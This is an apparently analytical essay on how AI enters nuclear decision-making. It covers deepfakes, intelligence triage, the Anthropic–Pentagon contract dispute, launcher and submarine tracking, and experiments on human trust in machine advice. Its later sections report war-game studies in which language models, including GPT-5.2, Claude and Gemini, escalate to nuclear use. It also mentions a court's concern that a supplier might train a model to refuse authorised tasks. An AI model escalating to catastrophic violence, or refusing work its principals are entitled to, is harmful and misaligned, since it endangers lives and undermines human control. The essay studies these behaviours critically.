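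Predictive maintenance of bombers is a closer case. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) describes maintenance and logistics as areas where armed forces can gain from AI fairly easily, but notes the concern that even these uses could contribute indirectly to a catastrophe. A mechanic can catch a wrong report about one aircraft. But if an update made the model ground most of the bomber force during a crisis, the president might have fewer options and more reason to worry about the missiles in their silos. That fleet-wide error might pass the test, unlike an error about one aircraft, depending on how quickly mechanics could correct it.

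A leader's private use of a chatbot would entangle AI with nuclear command if, during a crisis, the leader asked whether an adversary was bluffing and relied on the answer. Getting help with a speech about farming would not count. Because private use involves no military equipment, an inspection of every computer in NC3 would not reveal it. Leaders have always taken advice from friends and newspapers, some of it bad, but a leader's staff can read the same newspaper and point out a mistake, whereas the leader may be the only person who sees the chatbot's answer.

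## How new data, actors and domains bring AI into nuclear calculations

A leader might consult a chatbot on the same phone that receives rumours, satellite photographs and deepfakes (convincing videos, images or sound recordings fabricated or altered with AI). In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Dumbacher points out that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. Shanahan describes a decision to use nuclear weapons as the end of a process that depends on many connected systems in every military domain. More kinds of data now enter that process, more governments and companies can affect it, and armed forces compete in more of the places where its sensors and weapons operate. All three trends began before modern AI, but they give armed forces reasons to use it.

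### More data than people can read

Governments once had a near monopoly on satellite photographs. In 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute used commercial satellite photographs to find more than 100 missile silos under construction in western China. Their discovery changed public estimates of how large China's nuclear force might become, although a photograph of a silo does not show whether it will hold a missile. Besides photographs, intelligence agencies collect radio and telephone signals, recordings from undersea microphones, and social media posts.

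Officials could use some of this material directly in assessing a nuclear warning. Dumbacher writes that if American sensors detected a threat, officials would try to verify it with secret and public sources, which might include satellite data on known military sites, foreign leaders' recent statements, news reports and social media. Officers and civil servants would then choose what to pass to the president. They could read very little in the few minutes available, so any software that sorted the material would largely determine what they saw.

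An invented example shows how such sorting can change an estimate. Suppose that 100,000 photographs arrive each day, that ten of them show a missile launcher outside its base, and that analysts have time to look at about 1,000. A model finds nine of the ten launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other photographs. The analysts then have about 1,009 photographs to check, nine of which show launchers. Without the model, they would probably have found none.

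But the analysts would not see the tenth launcher unless they looked through the photographs that the model had rejected. If they checked 1,000 of those at random every day, they would find a missed launcher about once every three months. They would therefore learn within hours how often the model raised false alarms, but very slowly how often it missed launchers. Their count of the adversary's forces could stay too low for a long time.

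An estimate of intent can also overstate the threat. A model that looks for launchers leaving their bases will show analysts only the ones that left. Nine launchers on the road look alarming to anyone who does not know that nine are on the road most days. Designers could have the software show the usual number beside each day's count.

There is good evidence that machine-learning models now sort and summarise American military intelligence. Besides the image models of Project Maven, the armed forces use Claude, a family of language models made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among their uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). It is not publicly known whether any of this output has been used in a nuclear decision.

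More data could also make nuclear decisions safer, since an analyst with five independent sources is more likely to catch an error in one of them. A study by NTI (2025) lists greater confidence in warning among the opportunities that AI and commercial technology offer. It also lists a less familiar danger, that AI and large collections of data could help attackers target the people responsible for nuclear security. The growth in data came from cheap satellites, cameras and phones, not from AI. But AI lets agencies use material they would otherwise have had to ignore, which makes them more dependent on the systems that sort it.

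### Faked recordings

Deepfakes have already appeared in a war involving a nuclear power. Dumbacher cites a 2022 video in which Ukraine's president seemed to tell Ukrainians to put down their weapons, and a 2023 video in which President Putin seemed to announce a full mobilisation. In June 2025 somebody imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. Vandenbroeck writes in *AI Is Supercharging Disinformation Warfare* that the forged messages went to three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress. Baig, a researcher in Islamabad, worries that a similar deception could target officials with access to nuclear controls. No public evidence links any of these forgeries to a change in nuclear alert.

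Dumbacher's most extreme example is a deepfake that convinces a leader that a nuclear attack has begun. This seems unlikely where warning officers can see the data from their own sensors, because a fake video would not create a heat signature for infrared satellites to detect or a track on radar. Her other examples are more plausible because the sensors would detect a real event, and the fake would change only how the leader interpreted it. After watching a fake, a leader might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or Chinese live-fire exercises for an assault on American allies.

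Fakes also weaken genuine evidence. Suppose that a real video of missile crews preparing to fire would surface 20 per cent of the time if an attack were coming, and 0.2 per cent of the time if it were not. Seeing such a video would multiply the odds of an attack by 100. Now let *f* be the probability that forgers release an equally convincing fake, whether or not an attack is coming. If we ignore cases in which both appear, the multiplier becomes

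(0.2 + *f*) / (0.002 + *f*).

| Chance of a fake | How much a convincing video multiplies the odds of an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 2% | 10 |
| 20% | About 2 |

A leader unaware of how common fakes had become would raise the estimate a hundredfold when the video justified only doubling it, while one who assumed every video was fake would ignore the genuine one.

Forgery is much older than AI, as Drollette (2026) illustrates with the story of the Trojan Horse in *Introduction*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But AI has changed the cost and quality of imitating a particular person. Governments may also use such imitations. Brookings (2023) proposed a formal process for deciding when the United States should use deepfakes against high-profile targets.

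Wilde (2025) argues in *Pyrite or Panic?* that institutions can protect against deepfakes better than digital tools can. Most of Dumbacher's proposals are institutional. She wants agencies to track where AI-derived information came from, and notes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, already labels reports that contain machine-generated material. She would allow only verified, unaltered data into the conference calls held to assess a threat. Congress might also require that intelligence staff have time to check the information behind a nuclear first strike. The United States can take that time because it could still retaliate if it waited.

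These rules would work better for an official briefing than for a leader's own phone. Dumbacher concedes that policymakers may believe what they have seen themselves over an intelligence assessment. In that case, the best protection may be an adviser the leader trusts enough to listen to.

### Three large nuclear powers and their neighbours

Early-warning systems developed around a contest between two large nuclear powers. China's growing arsenal is adding a third, and North Korea now has missiles that can reach the United States. Two states form one pair in which either can misread the other, three states form three pairs, and the nine nuclear-armed states form 36, though most of those pairs have no serious quarrel.

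Three powers also find it harder to agree on how many weapons are enough. Two states can both be satisfied with equal numbers. Suppose instead that three states have arsenals of *a*, *b* and *c* weapons, and that the first two each want to match both of their rivals combined. Then

*a* ≥ *b* + *c* and *b* ≥ *a* + *c*.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2*c*, so they can both get what they want only if the third state has no weapons. The argument depends on states wanting to match numbers. A state that only wants enough surviving weapons to retaliate can ignore much of what its rivals build, unless it starts to doubt that its weapons would survive.

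This three-way contest makes AI more attractive because the same analysts have to watch more forces. It also makes the models harder to train. The United States has watched Soviet and Russian exercises for decades, but China's larger force is new and some of its practices are presumably still forming. A model trained on ordinary Russian exercises might flag an ordinary Chinese one as unusual.

Regional nuclear rivalries add a further complication because they are linked. India has to consider China as well as Pakistan, so an American sensor or weapon aimed at China could lead China, then India, then Pakistan to change their forces. This is a forecast, and domestic politics or money could keep any of these governments from reacting.

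A third party can also try to start a crisis between two states. During the November 2008 terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the call and later identified the caller as a militant in a Pakistani jail. The caller did not use AI, but voice cloning could let someone who can't imitate voices try the same thing in several capitals at once.

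Still, the 2008 alert passed without a war, and the two governments can check a suspicious message against their own sources or by calling each other. Requiring staff to ring back on a known number before acting would defeat most voice imitations, even good ones. This rule is most likely to fail when two governments have stopped talking, or when a forged message arrives during a real attack, as happened during the Mumbai attacks. In a crisis among three large powers, an attack would also have more suspects. If somebody disabled an American warning satellite during a confrontation with China, Washington would have to consider whether Russia had done it, and software that gave a confident answer might cut the inquiry short.

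### Suppliers and their terms

Governments now buy much of the imagery, network capacity and software they rely on from private companies. A supplier can affect military operations by refusing to allow certain uses of its product, changing it or withdrawing it. The best-documented dispute over an AI model's terms of use began in 2025 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

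The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual prohibitions and could not directly see how the military used its models.

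In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do with purchased data. He accepted that the government, not a private company, makes military decisions and was free to choose another supplier.

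The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on its use of AI. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) quoted its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying the department would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reported that he also said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said in a podcast interview reported by The Republic that he refused a list of exceptions because he could not predict everything the military might want AI for over the next 20 years.

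One of the exceptions they discussed concerned a missile attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December Michael asked what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence. The Inquirer described an intercontinental missile instead of hypersonic ones and dated the meeting to January. Michael later said that Anthropic had offered him an exception for the hypersonic case. This supports the company's account of what it was willing to sign, but not its denial of what Amodei reportedly said.

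On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. The Republic reported that the military had six months to phase out Anthropic's model Claude, which was deeply embedded in classified systems, including some in use in the war with Iran.

The courts have since disagreed, partly because they applied different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge noted that the company had no access to its models once they were inside national security systems, and that the government conceded the models were no riskier than other opaque AI models. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to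 one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The judges added that they had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions.

The two findings are less contradictory than they look, because a supplier with no access to a model after delivery can still determine much of its behaviour by training it beforehand. The buyer would then have to find any unwanted refusal by testing, which would be as hard as finding any other rare fault.

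The case was still open in November. Morse (2026) expected the full appeals court to rehear it, although the government opposed a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Seventeen former national security officials had also asked the court to reconsider, arguing that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to such a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

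Neither of the disputed restrictions was about nuclear command. A defence official told The Washington Post, in a report The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that no policy of letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons was under consideration. The dispute matters for nuclear decisions because Claude was already in the intelligence and planning systems around them. Whether or not replacing it is good policy, the replacement would have different faults and a new test record. If the change came during a crisis, analysts would have to learn those faults while relying on its output.

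Military suppliers have always had some leverage over their buyers, but AI changes the nature of that leverage. The maker and buyer of a jet engine largely agree on what the engine is for. A general-purpose model has uses that neither side foresaw when they signed the contract, and its maker may know more than the buyer about where it fails. The maker therefore has a reason to limit how the model is used, and the buyer has a reason to fear those limits, because one that seems harmless in peacetime might block something urgent in war.

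### Space and cyberspace

Michael's main example came from Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defence, which would put weapons in space. He imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, too little time for a human operator to pick out the target by eye. He considered automatic interception low-risk because it would happen in space, against an attacking object.

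If software fires an interceptor when there is no missile, the United States usually loses only the interceptor, whereas a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions. But the software would have to classify the data as an attack before firing, and leaders would probably hear of that classification at once. News of the automatic response could then look to warning officers like confirmation of the attack, although the warning and the response came from the same data. Designers could reduce this danger by reporting the interception and the sensor evidence separately.

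Missile defence also affects the other side's calculations. A state that expects to have only a few missiles left after a first strike must consider whether the attacker could shoot those down. Governments argued about this throughout the Cold War, and AI adds to the problem because it may make interception faster.

In cyberspace, a single piece of software can connect conventional and nuclear tasks. Anthropic's military terms allowed both intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, so an analyst estimating a rival's intentions and an operator trying to enter its networks could use the same model. A flaw in that model might affect both tasks, though no public evidence shows that this has happened in an operation near nuclear forces.

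### Finding missile launchers that move

A missile on a truck survives by being somewhere the enemy does not expect. To destroy it, an attacker has to find the truck, identify it and track it until a weapon arrives. At 50 kilometres an hour, a launcher can travel 25 kilometres during an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight, probably far enough to survive a warhead aimed at its old position. AI can shorten the time between photographing a launcher and recognising it, but a satellite still has to take the photograph.

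The political scientist James Johnson, quoted by Coda Story, expects AI on drones to help by alerting commanders to suspicious movements of troops and mobile launchers. Even imperfect tracking could worry the state that owns the launchers. Suppose a state has 50 launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, five launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent.

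Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the attacker's software has found a flaw in the camouflage that all 50 launchers use, which would raise the chance of destroying each to 99.9 per cent. The chance of losing all of them rises to about 10 per cent. The owner would find such a common-cause failure hard to rule out. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* explains why a rival's progress in AI is harder to judge than its progress with nuclear weapons was. Some officials doubted an early Soviet nuclear test even though British and American aircraft had collected radioactive particles from it on paper filters, and a better algorithm leaves no such physical evidence.

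For the attacker, by contrast, even a 98 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would leave at least one of the 50 intact about two times in three, and one nuclear missile can destroy a city. The same tracking system could therefore be too unreliable for anyone to risk a first strike but still good enough to frighten the other side. The launchers' owner might respond by building more missiles, sending launchers out of their bases earlier in a crisis or planning to fire sooner. Each of these steps would give the attacker's own warning officers more to worry about.

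Mobile launchers have been hard to destroy in practice. During the 1991 Gulf War, aircrews from the American-led coalition reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers for Iraq's Scud missiles. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned afterwards, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Many of the targets were apparently decoys or ordinary trucks. Sensors have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence of how often a modern search would succeed, but it is a good reason to distrust an attacker's own count.

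Decoys work against learned models too. Suppose the owner of the 50 launchers adds 450 decoys, and a model recognises 90 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 20 per cent of the decoys for launchers. It will report 135 targets, of which only 45 are real. An attacker who strikes every reported target needs three times as many weapons as it would without the decoys, and still misses five launchers.

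Edward Geist, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, told Coda Story that an adversary can deceive a model by inverting the techniques researchers use to improve it. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his conclusion that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", making forces harder to find and so helping to preserve nuclear deterrence. Others expect AI to give one side a decisive advantage. Perry World House cites an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the prospect of a rival's superintelligent AI, far more capable than people, could create an opening for a preventive strike.

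Geist's argument is stronger for the near future, because an attacker has to defeat nearly every hiding place while the owner needs only a few that work. But it does not remove the owner's fear, since the owner cannot be certain the decoys have fooled anyone.

### Finding submarines

Seawater gives submarines protection that trucks lack. It absorbs light and most radio waves within a short distance, so cameras and radars cannot follow a submarine at depth. Sound travels much further, but changes in temperature, pressure and saltiness bend it, and a modern submarine may be quieter than the sea around it.

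The search for submarines also long predates AI. The US Navy began laying networks of underwater microphones in the 1950s and tracked many Soviet submarines with them. A learned model might add the ability to pick a faint, repeated pattern out of the noise from thousands of sensors. It might also combine sound with other traces, such as small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, which are detectable only at short range.

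Searching a large area produces false contacts even with a good model. If software checks 10,000 patches of sea every hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one patch out of 1,000, it will produce ten false contacts an hour, or 240 a day. A real submarine should produce a series of contacts along a path that a vessel could follow, and a model might be good at recognising such a series, which would be a real advance. But the series ends whenever the submarine passes out of range. A day later, a submarine moving quietly at five knots (about nine kilometres an hour) could be anywhere in an area larger than England.

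A given chance of detection matters more to a state with fewer submarines at sea. If a state has eight at sea and an enemy can track each half the time, the chance that it is tracking all eight at once is about 0.4 per cent, provided the outcomes are independent. For a state with one submarine at sea, the minimum Britain maintains, the chance is 50 per cent. Its government might therefore react to a rumoured breakthrough in detection that a state with a larger fleet could ignore.

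Predictions that the oceans will become transparent depend on many technologies improving together, including sensors, batteries, undersea communications and AI. Software can make better use of a weak signal only if the signal reaches a sensor. Nobody outside the navies concerned can measure how close any of them has come to this goal, and a government that had succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret.

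### Stopping missiles before launch

An armed force that doubts it can shoot missiles down may try to stop them from being launched. American officers call such operations "left of launch" because they come before the launch on a timeline that runs from left to right. They include bombing launchers, jamming missile crews' communications, and using cyber attacks to sabotage missiles or their control systems.

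Some of these operations have gone beyond planning. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014. Many North Korean tests failed afterwards, but the reporters could not establish how many failed because of sabotage rather than poor engineering. South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, has publicly announced a plan called Kill Chain to detect preparations for a North Korean missile attack and strike first.

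To stop a missile before launch, commanders have to know where it is and whether its crew is preparing to fire or conducting an exercise. They get this information from the same image models, intercepted signals and summaries that they use against other targets. Those tools therefore become part of a contest over nuclear forces, even if their designers never considered nuclear weapons.

The connection is closest where one kind of missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, as China's DF-26 can. An image model might correctly identify a DF-26 launcher but not whether its missile was nuclear. Commanders who used the model to protect an airbase from conventional attack could destroy part of China's nuclear force by accident, and Chinese leaders might not believe it was an accident.

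Cyber sabotage causes a different kind of doubt, because a government that found an intruder in its missile command system would not know how many of its weapons still worked. It might decide to fire sooner, or let more officers give the order, to be sure it could retaliate. The attacker could not be confident that the sabotage would work either. Using it once might reveal it, so there would be few chances to measure how often it failed.

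Supporters of these operations can reply that relying on interceptors is worse. Interceptors are expensive and miss some of their targets, and a single nuclear missile that gets through could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Disabling the missile on the ground would save those lives, and a cyber attack might disable it without killing its crew. This argument is strongest for operations against a state with few missiles, such as North Korea, because there is some chance of stopping them all. But such a state also has the most reason to fire early if it expects an attempt to disable them.

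Governments adopted these plans before they had today's AI, mainly because of the growing number of missiles aimed at them. Better models could make the plans more practical by finding launchers and detecting launch preparations sooner. Commanders would then have to act on a prediction made before satellites or radar could detect a launch.

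## Experiments on machine advice in nuclear crises

Before commanders act on such a prediction, they have to decide how far to trust it, and they can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is better than one's own judgement.

An experiment has to measure both to show whether people use a tool well. Suppose a tool gives the right answer in 950 of 1,000 assessments, and overruling it always turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one.

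| What the user does | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrules one answer in five at random | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Overrules 60% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones | 20 | 19 | 39 |

The tool's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by 19 to 1 here, so overruling it reduces errors only if the user is more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. Distrusting every answer equally makes the results much worse, although the two kinds of error may not be equally serious. A finding that people distrust machines therefore does not by itself show whether they decide well or badly.

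### How people treat machine advice

The experiment closest to nuclear command was a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through an imagined crisis. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) describe it in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The US State Department sponsored the project, which drew on specialists in nuclear command, AI and conflict. Players had more confidence in human than in machine sources of decision support, and they discounted information from AI tools. The report recommends further study of the size of this gap.

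This result cannot show whether the players were wrong to discount the machines, because that depends on how accurate each source was. Wehsener and colleagues also did not know whether the players would trust AI more if they were more familiar with it. Policymakers in the project knew too little about AI to suggest ways of evaluating it, so some of their distrust may have been ordinary caution about something unfamiliar.

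In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how familiarity with AI affects people's responses to its advice, using a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and the researchers compared their responses to suggestions from an AI program and a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The participants were members of the public doing a task with a definite answer and no lives at stake, so the experiment cannot show how a warning officer would behave.

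Schwartz and Horowitz studied a different kind of belief in machines. They asked British members of Parliament (MPs) and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. Each person read a randomly chosen version of the warning. In some versions, Russia did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. In others, it threatened a nuclear attack that either people would order or a computer would launch automatically.

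Participants found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. There was also some evidence in all three samples that automating the threat made it more credible or more effective, though Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The reasoning is that a leader might back down from a suicidal threat, whereas a computer would carry it out as programmed. Automated threats also had drawbacks for the state making them. Compared with vague threats, they made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament.

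None of this measures trust in a machine's advice. Someone can believe both that an enemy's computer will fire and that its warning data are worthless, a combination that would make the threat more frightening. The participants were also only reading about a crisis, so their answers may not predict what they would do in one.

### Why the results differ

Experience with AI could explain part of the difference between the tabletop exercise and the aircraft experiment. If the tabletop players had used AI very little, their distrust would match what Horowitz and Kahn found among the least experienced people. With some practice, those players might come to trust the tools too much before they learned where the tools failed.

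Horowitz has since proposed a broader pattern in how people trust a technology over its life. In an early "hype period", they think it works better than it does and stop looking for errors. Later, the technology may improve faster than its reputation, leaving a "trust gap" in which people reject good advice. The tabletop result does not fit this pattern well, because the players distrusted a technology at an early stage. But people may be enthusiastic about AI in general and still refuse to rely on it in a nuclear crisis. The players' distrust may also have been justified, if the tools of 2023 deserved little confidence.

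High stakes probably make people more cautious when they have enough time. With only minutes to decide, they may accept the machine's answer because they cannot check it, or turn to a colleague they already trust. To separate the effects of stakes and time pressure, researchers could give officers the same advice with either two or twenty minutes to decide, and vary how serious a mistake would be.

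The results also depend on participants' jobs. In the British experiment, members of the public thought automated threats were more likely to cause accidental nuclear use, but MPs did not, so an experiment with only the public would have given a misleading picture of politicians. MPs are also an imperfect substitute for the few people who would take part in a nuclear decision. They do not assess sensor data, and the officers who do this work have training and procedures that a survey cannot reproduce.

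### What language models do in war games

Other researchers have put language models in the decision-maker's place. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a war game. Most models escalated, and some began arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note that the escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

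In *Human vs. Machine*, published the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts by giving both the same imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. But the game had no nuclear options, so it could not show whether the models would use nuclear weapons more readily than people.

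The models in those experiments are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested three newer ones: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

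One of the invented states had 1,944 warheads and the other had 347 but a much larger army. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. They chose from 30 actions, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

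Each description had a number that the models did not see. A nuclear strike on a military target counted as 450, a threat to destroy major cities as 850, and all-out nuclear war as 1,000. The side that chose the higher number generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Once a model chose a nuclear action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. Only the side whose action had changed learned that the change was an accident.

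| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's 14 games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 or above (tactical nuclear use) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or above (threat of strategic attack) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but in two games it chose a lower nuclear action and the accident rule raised that action to 1,000. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario that described an imminent enemy strike.

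Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down. After moves at or above the level of tactical nuclear use, opponents de-escalated 18 per cent of the time according to the main text and 14 per cent according to the appendix. The small sample is a bigger problem than this discrepancy, since the appendix counts only 28 such moves.

### What the 95 per cent figure means

Press reports made one figure from Payne's paper famous but applied it to different things. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* first said that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of the scenarios, then gave the same figure for nuclear signalling (threats, alerts and demonstrations).

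The paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and that at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent. Each figure represents 20 of the tournament's 21 games. The one game without tactical nuclear use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". Computer Weekly mistakenly gave GPT-5.2's rate of tactical use as 79 per cent, which is Gemini's rate.

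The figure for nuclear use may still be slightly too high. Payne counted every action numbered 450 or more, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats and preparations. He records three cases in which a state threatened strategic attack before anyone had used nuclear weapons in the game. If these were three separate games and nobody fired later in any of them, the true count would be 17 games out of 21, or 81 per cent. Some of the counted strikes may also have been accidents, as GPT-5.2's two all-out wars were. Even so, the models used nuclear weapons in a large majority of games.

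A rate per game also sounds more alarming than a rate per decision. Two players made about 31 decisions in an average game. If each decision had the same independent probability *p* of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − (1 − *p*)³¹.

Setting this equal to 0.95 gives a *p* of about 9 per cent. Real decisions in a crisis are not independent, but the calculation shows that models could choose a non-nuclear option more than nine times in ten and still use nuclear weapons in nearly every game. Such a low rate per decision would not be reassuring in a real crisis, where a single use would be disastrous, but it matters when comparing Payne's games with experiments that involve only one decision.

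### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when a game had a deadline. In nine games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a limit of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the end won. Without such a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games and lost all four against other models. With one, it reached that level in every game and won six of eight. Claude won all six of its games against other models without such a deadline but only two of six with one, although its average level of escalation barely changed.

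In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 mostly acted with restraint for 18 turns. On turn 19 it was losing and chose several nuclear strikes on military targets, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2 had so often threatened more than it did. The forecast was reasonable given that record, but the approaching deadline had made GPT-5.2's past behavior a poor predictor of its next move.

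Payne suggests that training GPT-5.2 on human ratings of its answers gave it a high threshold for escalation but not an absolute limit. He acknowledges that outsiders cannot test this without details of how OpenAI trained the model.

The effect of the deadlines is also hard to separate from the effect of the rest of each scenario, because Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The First Strike scenario stated that failing to act first meant "certain destruction" and that success required decisive nuclear action. Another stated that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered", so models that used nuclear weapons in these games were partly following their briefings.

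The best evidence that the deadline had a separate effect comes from a contest over mineral deposits, whose briefing did not mention nuclear weapons or national survival. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games in that scenario. In one, its reasoning for the final turn was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat. However, the scenario was also winner-take-all, so the deadline was not the only pressure.

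### How much the prompts determine

Payne anticipated the objection that his Cold War setting had steered the models. He answered that each model played both sides and the three still behaved differently. This shows that the setting did not fully determine their behaviour, but it could still have pushed all three towards escalation.

The rules of the game also encouraged escalation by rewarding the side that escalated further, and the briefings warned repeatedly that backing down would bring disaster. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which Payne found "somewhat alarming". Real leaders can gain from a concession if it ends a war, but in the game it mostly moved a player closer to losing, so people might have avoided concessions too. The experiment had no human players for comparison, so the results cannot show that the models were more willing than people to use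 nuclear weapons under these rules.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much a small change to a prompt can matter. Nine models advised an invented country in a board game about a resource called "oranium". Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them on the last turn guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. In one version, the country was already winning and did not need to launch.

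In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Telling the model to write out all its reasoning in English raised the rate for the English prompt to 93 per cent. When Touchent used the English prompt but asked for reasoning in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the differences between 0, 40 and 93 per cent are much too large to be chance. The strategic facts were the same throughout, so an organisation that tested the model with one set of instructions could easily misjudge how it would behave with another.

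Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger test with less dramatic scenarios. Experts wrote 151 of them, including 76 about whether to escalate a crisis, and eight models recommended actions for real states. Each model answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent.

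GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, with strikingly different results.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses for a real state | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no short deadline | Lead a state through a game of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state through a game of up to 20 turns | 100% of games |
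| Touchent | Make the last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Payne's rates cover whole games and include accidents and the highest threats. But these differences in counting cannot explain a range from under 2 per cent to nearly 100. Although the later experiments do not replicate Payne's game, they make it hard to call GPT-5.2 simply cautious or aggressive. Its behaviour depended heavily on the situation, as a person's would, and on how the researchers set the task.

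### Consistency

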